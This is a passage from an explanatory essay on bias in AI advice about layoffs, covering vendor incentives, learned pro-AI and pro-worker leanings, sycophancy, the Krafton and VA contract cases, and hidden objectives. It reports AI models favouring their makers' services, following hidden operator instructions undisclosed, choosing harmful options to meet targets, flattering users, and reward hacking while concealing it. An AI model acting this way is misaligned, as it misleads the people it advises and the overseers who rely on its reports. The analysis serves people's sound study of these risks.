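*The Quiet Bundling*, a Substack article, found a larger preference among coding agents. When free to choose which company's AI service to build into a program, Claude used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always used OpenAI's. When told that the rival's service was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude didn't. Each agent's familiarity with its maker's tools could explain part of this. Still, a manager who has decided to automate should get a competing quote before accepting the AI's choice of supplier.

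These findings concern which AI product a model favours. They don't show a broader learned bias towards buying AI over employing people. Nor do they show that any developer has trained a model to recommend job cuts, or that the favouritism they measured was deliberate.

### What holds sellers back

Commercial bias isn't inevitable, because models given the same instruction behaved very differently. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended payday loans, while other leading models usually did. But a manager can use these differences only if the vendor discloses which model its product uses. Even then, a model that passes one test can fail another, as Claude did on disclosing sponsorship.

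Developers also publish rules on what operators may make a model do to users. A manager can hold a vendor to these rules, but only a test of the actual product can show how the model behaves under that vendor's instructions.

AI companies also state limits on advertising. According to Qiu and Mei, who reviewed company policies as of May 2026, OpenAI says that ads in ChatGPT appear below the answer, are clearly labeled and don't influence the answer. It shows them to eligible users of its Free and Go plans, so a manager on a company account would probably see none. Microsoft also puts ads below Copilot's answers, while Google allows them within its AI Overviews in some markets. Anthropic has promised to keep ads and unrequested product placements out of Claude.

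There is some outside evidence that OpenAI keeps to the first of these limits. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found that ChatGPT's ads appeared below the response and separate from its text. But these policies cover the companies' own products, so a promise about ads in ChatGPT doesn't show what instructions an HR-software firm has given an assistant built on the same model.

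Ads can also reach an agent through the outside tools it uses. Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible tool servers, which supply agents with data and services, and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57%. Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and server operators had often inserted the ads themselves. The researchers could not check another 159,724 servers that require a login, which probably include many of the business tools that a workforce-planning agent would use.

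### From flights to layoffs

The same mechanism easily extends to staffing advice, since many models follow an operator's hidden instruction without disclosing it or saying anything false. The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed that people often follow such advice without noticing the bias. *The Illusion of Choice* is closer to business decisions. In a simulated decision task with known right answers, hidden instructions combined with corrupted sources reduced people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. AI agents making the decisions themselves lost up to 28 points.

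The percentages from the flight experiment don't carry over to layoff recommendations. The two flights differed mainly in price, so favouring the sponsor was plainly bad for the customer. Bias is easier to hide in a layoff recommendation because it depends on forecasts that reasonable people dispute. A model could favour the seller just by assuming that 1% of revenue is at risk instead of 4%. In the example of the 24 posts, that change alone turns a first-year loss of $220,000 into a gain of $620,000.

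Other differences favour the manager. A company can ask its finance department to check the assumptions, get a second quote and negotiate for weeks, which few people do when buying a plane ticket. Models may also be more careful when jobs are at stake, though the loan test is a reason not to count on it. None of these experiments tested layoff advice from a model that a vendor had instructed to favour automation, so the size of the effect on such advice is unknown.

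The manager can at least find out who has a motive. A vendor should be able to say whether it earns more if the jobs are cut, which model its assistant uses, and whether the assistant's standing instructions mention the vendor's own products. If it refuses to show those instructions, the advice may still be unbiased, but the manager would be unwise to let the same vendor supply both the case for the cut and the software that replaces the staff.

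## The case that the recommendation reflects leanings learned in training

In the invented example, the model recommended the cut in 50 of 100 runs even without the vendor's instructions. That rate may still be too high or too low, because a leaning towards or against cuts learned in training would bias it too.

Precautions against a vendor's hidden incentives do little about a leaning the model learned in training. The vendor can disclose the model's standing instructions, and they may contain nothing suspicious. A second opinion from another company's model may not help either if both models learned from much the same text.

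### How a model picks up a preference nobody paid for

The business writing in a model's training text is a skewed sample of business decisions. Companies announce their AI projects and publish case studies of the ones that worked. They have less reason to write about the ones they dropped, and few articles cover support departments that stayed the same size. A model also learns which words usually accompany praise. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that researchers found models treat "commoditization" as outdated and "augmentation" as progressive. If a manager's files don't clearly support one answer, associations like these may determine what the model recommends.

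Training on people's ratings may add to the leaning if raters usually prefer "retrain the team" to "dismiss 24 people" because it sounds kinder or more ambitious, even for firms where retraining is the wrong choice. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of this training, to make models helpful, honest and harmless, carry assumptions that correlate with left-leaning principles. This is an argument about values, not a measurement, but training a model to avoid harm could plausibly make it less likely to recommend dismissals.

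An experiment on news sources shows that models can acquire preferences without a sponsor. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. Models from different companies tended to share the strong preferences, possibly because they learned from overlapping web text. Later training mattered too, since two models built on the same base but trained differently afterwards had markedly different preferences. Telling models to ignore the source mostly didn't work.

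A leaning can also reflect useful knowledge. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision, a broadly sensible difference given that the journal publishes medical research. An experienced consultant also starts with expectations about what usually works. Such expectations become a bias when they are stronger than the evidence supports, or when they persist despite facts that should have changed the answer.

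### The evidence that models favour AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including several from mid-2026. They first asked the models for top-five lists of investments, fields of study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in about 75% of the lists, and where it appeared, it usually ranked first (average rank 1.23). The share ranged from 41% for investments to nearly all lists for start-up ideas and fields of study.

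The lists alone don't prove much. AI may well be the best field for a start-up in 2026, and the researchers asked for the "top" or "best" current options, which probably encourages fashionable answers. They therefore also asked for numbers they could check against official records.

For the salary test, the researchers found 495 pairs of US job records, each with one AI job and one other job in the same occupation, state and industry. The models estimated the pay for each job, and then the researchers swapped only the two job titles. An AI-related title raised the estimate by about 10%. In the records, standard pay was only 2.66% higher for the AI jobs, so the models had learned a real pattern but exaggerated it nearly fourfold.

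A further test asked how many degrees and other credentials particular university programmes had awarded. The models' estimates for AI programmes were about 28% more inflated than their estimates for neighbouring computing programmes. All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both tests, so a manager who asked three of them would have got three biased estimates. (The researchers switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, and a model that works through the problem might do better.)

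A similar exaggeration about software would matter to the firm with 60 support staff, but perhaps not much. If the software can handle 30% of the workload, it does the work of 18 people. A model that overstated this by 10% would put it at about 20, which would put two more jobs at risk but can't explain a recommendation to cut 24. Nobody has measured whether the error in salaries carries over to estimates of what software can do, and the error in those estimates could be larger.

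Models also favour AI when asked about HR itself. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at finding top candidates, and separately whether they agreed with the reverse. All ten scored between 0.29 and 1.04 on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favour AI. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.54, almost entirely because it disagreed that human-only hiring is better, since it barely agreed that AI-assisted hiring is better.

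### A penalty for caution about AI

The same pattern appears when models judge people. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite the self-introductions in 566 real résumés in four ways, without changing the qualifications. One version expressed trust in AI, one described using it pragmatically, one didn't mention it, and one was sceptical and stressed checking AI's work and keeping humans in charge. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé, seeing each pair in both orders.

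The sceptical version lost more often than it won against every alternative, with every model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the pragmatic version to the sceptical one by 72 percentage points (wins minus losses), and even the version that didn't mention AI beat the sceptical one by 62. Open enthusiasm was a less reliable advantage, since Gemini 3 Flash favoured the pragmatic version over the trusting one by 34 points. Caution seems to have hurt candidates more consistently than trust helped them. The effect was limited when candidates had different qualifications, so a much stronger candidate wouldn't necessarily lose by being sceptical.

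Mao and colleagues next asked what might happen if such hiring filled a company's board with people who trust AI. They wrote 154 business proposals, some sound and some with a fatal flaw, such as contradictory figures or a breach of regulations. Some proposals handed executive decisions to AI agents, while others concerned ordinary operations. Simulated boards then voted on the proposals, with all members of a board sharing the same attitude toward AI.

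| Attitude of the board's members | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting of AI | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral, pragmatic users of AI | 100% | 77.0% |
| AI not mentioned | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical of AI | 97.5% | 14.9% |

The sceptical board rejected most of the flawed proposals without rejecting more of the sound ones. But GPT-4o, now an old model, played every member of every board. The sceptical members' instructions also emphasised verification, so they could be expected to find more errors. The gap between 86.5% and 14.9% may be due more to telling a model to check things than to trust in AI, and it is weak evidence of how human directors would vote.

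The neutral board is more relevant to a manager who asks for advice without mentioning an attitude to AI. It approved flawed proposals that handed decisions to AI about 36 percentage points more often than flawed ordinary proposals. If current models behave similarly, a plan to replace support staff with software may get an easier review than a plan to move the same staff to another office.

### The evidence that models favour keeping workers

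When researchers asked models about something close to replacing people with AI, the models preferred the opposite. The earlier results might have suggested that they would recommend replacement whenever they could.

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026), Romasanta, Thomas and Levina gave leading models seven business dilemmas, each with two options. One was whether a firm should use technology for automation, which replaces workers, or for augmentation, which helps the same workers do more. Another was whether to put long-term or short-term growth first. The researchers ran more than 15,000 trials varying the prompt and more than 15,000 varying the company's context.

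A good adviser's answers should change with the company. A firm whose customers mostly want password resets has a stronger case for automation than one whose customers call about complicated insurance claims. But the models chose the same fashionable options almost regardless of context, which the researchers called "trendslop". They consistently preferred augmentation to automation, and better prompting changed the result by less than 2%. Rogelberg reports that asking for an analysis of pros and cons also often left their preferences unchanged.

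Older evidence on economic policy points in the same direction. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to act as a finance minister, central banker or other official and score policies from 0 to 100. Each policy description listed growth, unemployment, inflation and four other expected outcomes as high or low. Across 64,000 answers, high unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, more than any other outcome, while high growth raised it by only 3. In a repeat with one policy and four other models, unemployment again had the largest effect, lowering the score by 36 points with GPT-4o and 42 with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

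These weights depend partly on how much each outcome varied in the descriptions. High growth, for instance, was only 1.5 percentage points above low growth. A minister is also supposed to care about unemployment in a way that a company's finance director is not. But a model that gave unemployment the same weight when analyzing a company's accounts would recommend fewer layoffs than the figures justify.

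A preference for doing nothing could have the same effect. The news site 404 Media described a study by University College London's Causal Cognition Lab in which four older models answered yes-or-no moral questions and showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. Such a bias could favour keeping staff, since that usually means leaving things as they are.

The *BiasLab* results suggest that the same model can favour both AI and flexible work. All ten models that favoured AI-assisted hiring also favoured remote work over office work and a four-day week over a five-day one. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.66 for AI-assisted hiring, 0.94 for remote work and 0.88 for the four-day week. Guey and colleagues call these preferences rather than biases because there is no agreed standard for how many days people should work. These preferences may all come from recent management writing, where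 AI and flexible work are both popular.

### How far the preference for augmentation can be trusted

Real managers rarely have to choose between pure automation and pure augmentation. They can automate password resets, keep people for difficult calls and leave a few posts empty. In the trendslop study, ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of picking one. A model may therefore show a preference in a forced choice that it wouldn't show when writing a plan.

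The format of a question can also create an apparent preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings on the subject didn't hold up. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five older models with questions about English legal texts. Turning a choice between two labels into a yes-or-no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Most of the models leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreement. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should we cut staff?" and to "Should we keep everyone?"

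Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers a way to separate a model's view from the effect of the format. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models, with 1.35 million trials in all, and varied the wording, the order of the options and their labels independently. For two versions of a question that push in opposite directions, the probability that a model supports a given course is:

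p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's underlying view, from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly in favour), and m is the strength of the format's effect. The sign is plus when the format favours that course and minus when it works against it. A small s means the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other. As before, σ turns a number into a probability.

Suppose a model leans slightly towards a cut, with θ = 0.1, m = 0.3 and s = 0.2. It then recommends the cut 88% of the time with one version of the question and 27% of the time with the other. A manager who saw only one set of answers would think the model leaned strongly for or against cutting. The average, 57%, is much closer to its actual leaning.

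Huang found that the direction of these effects differs between models. The two Google models were biased towards the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable order effect were biased towards the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards the word "no", but GPT-5.6 Luna was biased towards an affirmative verdict whatever the labels. These biases persist in newer models and can push layoff advice either way.

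Letting models answer in their own words seems to help. When a second model recorded the decisions in those answers, the results agreed closely with ratings on a numerical scale. A manager should therefore ask for a written recommendation that covers several options, not a yes or no.

Format alone probably can't explain the trendslop result, because the preference for augmentation survived thousands of variations in the prompt. A harder objection is that nobody knows how often augmentation is the right answer. It may suit most companies, in which case a model that nearly always recommends it would usually be right. Trabelsi and colleagues could compare the models' salary estimates with official records, but no such record exists for which firms should have automated. The models' answers hardly changed with the context, but that is a fault only if some of the contexts favoured automation.

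Recommending "augmentation" also doesn't have to mean keeping everyone. If better tools let each of the 60 support staff handle 20% more calls, and the number of calls stays the same, 50 people can do the work. A model could recommend augmentation in every trial and still advise that firm to cut the ten extra posts. The study is good evidence that models tend to recommend helping workers do more, but weaker evidence that they would recommend protecting jobs.

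### What the two leanings predict about layoff advice

None of these experiments asked a model whether a company should lay people off, and studies that do are hard to find, so what follows is a prediction.

If training has made a model lean towards AI projects and against dismissals, it should tend to recommend a third course: buy the software, keep the staff and move them to more valuable work. This is excellent advice for some companies. At the invented firm, it means paying $300,000 a year for the licence without saving any salaries. Cutting 24 posts would produce a first-year gain of $900,000 before any lost revenue. To make up the $1.2 million difference in the first year, keeping everyone would have to bring in or protect about 4.3% more revenue than the cut does. The better-staffed department might manage that, but the AI would have to show how. Advice to keep everyone may be just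 as biased as advice to cut, even though it sounds cautious.

The wording of the question could determine which leaning matters more. Asked "How much of this work could AI do?", a model that overrates AI may give too high a figure. Its reluctance to recommend cuts may be stronger when the question is "Should we dismiss 24 people?", which draws attention to the people. A manager who asks only the first question and works out the layoffs alone may therefore plan them from an inflated figure, without that reluctance affecting the advice.

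The direction of a model's leaning also affects how reliable a given answer is. For example, if half the firms that ask should cut staff, two models that are equally accurate overall but lean in opposite directions would differ in how often their recommendations to cut are right.

| | Model that leans towards cuts | Model that leans against cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a cut when it is justified | 90% | 60% |
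| Recommends a cut when it isn't justified | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that a recommended cut is justified | 69% | 86% |
| Chance that advice to keep everyone is right | 86% | 69% |

If models do lean against layoffs, a recommended cut deserves somewhat more weight because it runs against the model's usual leaning, and advice to keep everyone deserves less. But this holds only if the recommendation is based on the company's facts. If the model recommended a cut because the manager seemed to want one, the manager learns nothing new from it.

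A pro-worker leaning may also not survive in a company's own system. *ManagerBench* (2025) put models in charge of business operations and made them choose between meeting their goals and avoiding harm to people. In some cases, a model acknowledged the harm in its reasoning but chose the harmful option anyway, citing its targets. In one scenario, a harvesting company judged the AI partly on labour costs and would keep it running only if it beat the industry's average efficiency. A manager who gives an agent a payroll cost target creates a similar conflict.

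Ordinary corporate language may be enough to change a model's judgment. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested models from eight companies and found that an instruction to maximise profit shifted their judgments of ambiguous safety signals by an average of 6.8 percentage points, although it never told them to ignore safety. The shift was still 5.4 points when the instruction listed concrete costs on both sides. This result concerns safety warnings rather than layoffs, and a shift of this size would leave most answers unchanged. But it suggests that a model's default against cuts could weaken once a company adds a line about shareholder value to its instructions.

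Models also differ in their defaults. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's online magazine, describes a test in which eight leading models advised on a colleague who might be unfit for a job with serious responsibilities. Some of the variation in whether they advised handling the matter informally or reporting it came from the models themselves, whose advice fell into four styles. A company that switches AI suppliers may therefore get different advice on its staff without any change in the business.

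## The case that the recommendation returns what the manager wanted

On this view, the bias in the advice comes from the manager who asks for it. The manager wants a cut, words the question accordingly, and takes the answer to the board as outside advice. A manager who types "Where can we cut 15%?" has already decided whether to cut, which is the main issue, before any model answers. Switching AI suppliers doesn't change that if the manager asks the new model the same question.

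At the invented firm, 15% of the support staff is nine people, and a hiring freeze would shrink the team by the same number in about nine months. A chatbot that answers the question as asked will pick nine posts to cut and may not mention the freeze.

That answer serves the manager's stated goal. It would become sycophantic if the chatbot also praised the 15% target because the manager seemed attached to it, or played down the risk of losing customers. Either way, the board may not know what the manager asked. If it sees only "AI analysis recommends removing nine posts", it will mistake the manager's target for a finding. The manager's goal then influences the board without its knowledge, much as a hidden incentive influences a user.

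### Does a flattering adviser make people more extreme?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that, on average, consulting a chatbot weakened people's initial leanings, in a study of about 1,500 US adults and 30 decision tasks. This contradicts the common fear that a manager inclined to cut staff will cut more after consulting an agreeable chatbot.

Each participant did ten of the tasks, which included investing money, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing a small sum with a stranger. After reading a task, they said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided alone. In others they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and usually told it their leaning in their opening message.

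The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and about 62% of the arguments it raised were on the participant's side. To see what this did to decisions, the researchers compared people who had leaned in opposite directions on the same task:

change in the gap = (effect of the chat on people leaning up) − (effect of the chat on people leaning down)

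"Up" means towards the higher number, such as giving the stranger more money. The chat lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.11 standard deviations and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.10. The result is negative because the gap between the two groups shrank, by 0.22 after rounding. Without a chat the gap was 1.03, so three minutes with a sycophantic chatbot closed about a fifth of it.

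Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push the groups apart. The survey asked them about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer. It also asked them to think of yes-or-no tasks in terms of confidence, and on that measure the gap still shrank, but by only 0.13 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even slanted advice contains information, and that people who know chatbots flatter can allow for the slant. In an invented example, one manager leans towards cutting 24 posts, another leans towards cutting 6, and the AI's honest estimate is 12. The AI shifts its figure towards what each manager seems to want. Each manager adjusts the advice for the flattery they expect, then settles halfway between the adjusted figure and their own.

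| | First manager cuts | Second manager cuts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| AI shifts its figure by 4, and both managers allow for 4 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| AI shifts its figure by 4, and neither manager allows for it | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| AI shifts its figure by 10, and both managers allow for only 4 | 21 | 6 | 15 |

The advice narrows the gap in every case, but least when the AI flatters more than the managers expect. The experiment found a similar pattern. In some chats, the chatbot had instructions to help participants feel confident in their leaning. This version was 59 points more likely to raise supporting arguments, and the groups barely converged, though they didn't move apart. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as we would expect if experience teaches people how much to discount the advice.

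On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after the normal chat. Convergence was greater when the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. These correlations support the explanation but don't prove it.

The experiment's normal chatbot seems to have been more sycophantic than most. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the normal chatbot, and sycophancy has not trended upward since 2024. Participants also liked the extra-sycophantic version slightly less, which gives developers little reason to build it.

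### Why an executive might be different

This is the best available evidence on sycophancy and decisions, and it should lower estimates of how often a chatbot persuades a neutral manager to cut staff. It is weaker evidence about an executive who already wants to.

Readers will allow for flattery only if they would rather know the truth. Participants in the experiment mostly did, because many tasks paid them for a good decision and none required them to convince anybody. Some tasks set their own interest against a stranger's, and the moral tasks showed no less convergence than the rest, but only a few dollars were at stake. An executive who has promised investors a 15% saving has a much stronger reason to accept a supportive answer without questioning it.

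The board is in a worse position than the manager to judge the recommendation. In the table's third row, the AI tells the first manager to cut 16 posts. The manager could work out that the figure is tilted toward what they already wanted, but a board that never learned which way the manager was leaning cannot correct for it.

The opening messages in the experiment also left the decision open. An AI could answer "I'm leaning toward sending a substantial amount" with an argument for either side, while a manager who asks "Where can we cut 15%?" is requesting a list. Participants had one short conversation per task, whereas an executive who dislikes an answer can ask something else. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm in matters tied to people's identity, which might include a chief executive's reputation for toughness.

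### Krafton: a new question after an unwelcome answer

In the Krafton case, the chief executive, Changhan Kim, had both money and reputation at stake. If a successful sequel to the game *Subnautica* pushed its studio's revenue past $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for each further dollar, up to a total of $250 million. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected a payment of $191.8 million in its base case, and Kim feared that he would look like a "pushover".

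According to Will's opinion, Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned Kim on June 2 that the company would very probably still owe the money even if it dismissed the studio's leaders for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit. Kim then turned to ChatGPT, which didn't flatter him either. The discouraging answer he later deleted was much the same as Park's warning.

He kept pursuing the idea and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the payment or take over the studio. The chatbot then drew up a plan in case the talks failed. It included a "pressure and leverage package", public messages about quality and fans' trust, and retention packages for important staff in case others resigned.

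Krafton told fans on the studio's websites that it had asked the two founders to lead the sequel again, and falsely claimed that they were considering it. It locked the studio out of Steam, the online shop that would sell the game, and its lawyers sent the founders a letter of demands. On June 27, with the talks stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date," and the dismissal letters went out four days later.

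The opinion is better evidence about Kim than about ChatGPT. He had his motive before the chat, and ChatGPT produced a plan when he asked for one. A human lawyer might have refused to write it or might have written a better one. Kim also didn't use the chatbot as cover. The dismissal letters said the leaders intended to release the game too early, and when Krafton switched to other reasons during the lawsuit, Will found those reasons pretextual. The case supports the claim that a determined executive can get useful help from a chatbot by changing the question, but not the claim that executives use its answers as cover.

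It was also far from an ordinary layoff, since the dispute was never about whether the studio had too many staff.

The plan failed when Will reinstated Ted Gill as the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the payment by as long as he had been out of office. Krafton later settled, and according to PC Gamer's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO immediately peaces out*, it agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's employees, including those who had joined after the acquisition.

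Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* uses the case to warn that an executive's prompts may not be legally privileged and can end up as evidence. A board can read them before any lawsuit by asking for the whole conversation, including any earlier attempts, along with the recommendation.

### The Veterans Affairs script: corrections in one direction

In early 2025, a presidential order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had tens of thousands of them. Sahil Lavingia was a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. On his second day, he wrote a script that used OpenAI models to decide whether each VA contract was "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. The script flagged more than 2,000.

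Lavingia published a version of the code, and ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, obtained the contracts that the script had flagged. ProPublica reporter Brandon Roberts told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that having both the prompt and the results let the team see where the script had gone wrong. Outsiders can rarely compare the two.

The script mainly instructed the model to spare whatever directly supported patient care. ProPublica found that the script didn't define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant "necessary", and that it showed the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model flagged internet service because the service was several steps removed from patients. For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, the model marked every field "not found" and still judged the contract "munchable"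 because it assumed the contract was for support services.

Corrections to the script also seem to have pushed it only toward flagging more contracts. ProPublica's review found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the script had failed to flag. Lavingia said that one section probably followed a complaint from someone at DOGE that an earlier version wasn't "aggressive enough".

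Other mistakes had nothing to do with what anyone wanted. The script valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The models were old, and they were searching the text for figures that were already in public databases. A 2026 model would probably avoid most of these errors, but it would still have to guess what "necessary" meant, and it might follow a one-sided instruction more reliably.

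Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and said he would never recommend that anyone simply act on his code's output. The VA says its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had since cancelled, but nobody has established how many the VA would have kept without the script. The total number of cancelled contracts is also unclear. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on a Senate committee had counted 655, dozens more than the VA had disclosed.

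This case also differs from an ordinary layoff because it involved contracts rather than employees. But a manager can easily make the same one-sided correction, and it inflates a recommendation even if the model is unbiased. Suppose a model, asked several times how many of the 60 posts to cut, is equally likely to answer 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16. The average is 12. A manager who asks again whenever the answer is below 14 will always stop at 14 or 16, so the figure that reaches the board will average 15. This takes an average of 2.5 attempts, and the manager may honestly think of the earlier ones as drafts.

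### Blaming AI for the cuts

Companies can also use AI to explain a cut they had planned for other reasons. "AI washing" first meant claiming that a product used AI when it didn't, but Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* explains that the term now also covers companies that disingenuously blame AI for job cuts.

Companies have a motive to blame layoffs on AI, because investors would rather hear that a company has adopted AI than that it hired too many people. Fortune (2026) reports that the research firm Oxford Economics suspected some companies of presenting layoffs as good news when the real cause was something like past over-hiring. HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that US employers cited AI as a factor in more than 54,000 layoffs in 2025 and tariffs in fewer than 8,000, a difference that economists found hard to believe.

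It is difficult to judge a single company. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, cut 4,000 workers and said that a much smaller team could do more with the tools the company was building. In January, Meta had cut about 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division as it moved money to AI devices. The Irish Times (2026) cites Meta's cuts as an example of a more ordinary reason, a shift towards more profitable business. AI influenced that decision, but it didn't take over the workers' jobs.

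The general evidence gives sceptics some support. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, describes a report by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that found no sign of AI disruption in US job-market data. In August, the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey told The Irish Times that he still hadn't seen compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work. But national data can't show whether one company's explanation is true, and the models available in late 2026 can do a good deal more than those behind the early-2026 figures. (Surveys of why firms cut are a separate source of evidence.)

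In most AI washing, a company says that AI can do the work. A company can also say that AI told it which posts to cut, and if it asked a chatbot, it has a document to support that claim. According to an article that the US law firm Bracewell (2026) links to, telling investors that AI flagged roles for elimination can sound savvy. Bracewell lawyer David Shargel warns that regulators may act if the explanation misleads shareholders. He adds that employees may not believe it, because they usually know how much AI their employer uses.

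### Does the AI's advice make a cut easier to order?

A manager might also want the recommendation for private reasons. Telling 24 people that they have lost their jobs is unpleasant, and the layoffs may feel less like the manager's own choice if an AI proposed them. *Blame the Machine?*, an article on computer-aided HR decisions, cites earlier research in which avoiding blame was a major motive for delegating unpopular decisions.

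In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to report for them, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", honesty fell to about 15%.

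The 15% figure looks worse than it is because any setting short of full accuracy counted as some cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead. Many people who would neither lie themselves nor write "report a six every time" were willing to set a goal and let the machine work out how to meet it. The instruction "Save 15% by June" is similar in that it sets a goal but leaves out who will be dismissed and why.

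The effect was much weaker, however, when people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as a manager using a chatbot does. About a quarter of these instructions asked for cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people. About half of the human assistants refused to cheat fully, although they earned money for following instructions, while the AI models (all now old) overwhelmingly complied. Likewise, a chatbot may write the case for a cut that somebody has already decided on when an HR director might object.

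An AI's advice can also serve as an excuse. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) found that people used AI advice to justify lying for profit. Ordering a layoff isn't lying, and it is often lawful and sometimes necessary, so these experiments suggest how AI advice might affect layoff decisions but don't measure how strong the effect is.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated self-flying drone through ten critical situations. When a support system left them only one action to choose, they felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. A recommendation that offers only "cut these 24 posts" could similarly make a manager feel less responsible for the cuts, which is another reason to ask for several options.

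*Hiding Behind Machines* describes several earlier studies in which people were reluctant to let algorithms make decisions that affected others. People who do hand over such decisions to escape blame may not succeed. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers judging bad outcomes that raised moral issues held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

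*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller difference in the same direction. When someone followed selfish advice, observers gave a human adviser a responsibility score of about 38 and an AI adviser about 36, where higher scores assign more of the responsibility to the adviser. On this evidence, a manager who wants to shift the blame for 24 dismissals could shift slightly more of it to a consultant than to an AI.

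## The case that the model has a goal it does not disclose

Unlike a sycophantic model, one with a hidden objective would pursue the same goal no matter who asked. It might recommend cutting 24 support posts because the cut advances a goal it acquired in training, then justify the advice with ordinary cost-per-call figures.

A model has a goal, in this sense, if aiming at some outcome explains its behaviour across many situations better than a list of separate habits would. It doesn't need to consciously wish for that outcome.

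### How training can produce a hidden objective

A model can acquire an undisclosed goal by accident. Developers often train a model with an automatic scoring system that imitates human raters, and that system can make mistakes, such as overrating reports that promise large savings. The model may then pick up the habit of promising large savings, which is a learned leaning. Or it may learn the broader goal of writing whatever the scoring system rates highly. Exploiting a scoring system's flaws is called reward hacking. The two models would look alike on staffing reports, but the second would exploit other flaws on other tasks. If the scoring system also marks down answers that admit to exploiting its flaws, training teaches the model to conceal that it does so.

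A developer could also plant a goal on purpose by training a model on examples in which it favours one party, and so could any firm that downloads an open model and trains it further. An operator's standing instructions can have much the same effect, but anyone who can see them can find and delete the line responsible. A goal acquired in training is stored in billions of numerical settings that nobody can simply read.

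The table compares a model that leans towards automation with one whose hidden objective is to raise a particular vendor's income.

| Situation | Leaning towards automation | Objective of raising the vendor's income |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sells call-handling software | Recommends cutting posts and buying software | Recommends cutting posts and buying the vendor's software |
| The vendor charges a monthly fee per employee and sells no such software | Recommends cutting posts and buying software | Recommends keeping the staff |
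| A rival's software is cheaper | Recommends the rival's | Leaves the rival out or finds fault with it |
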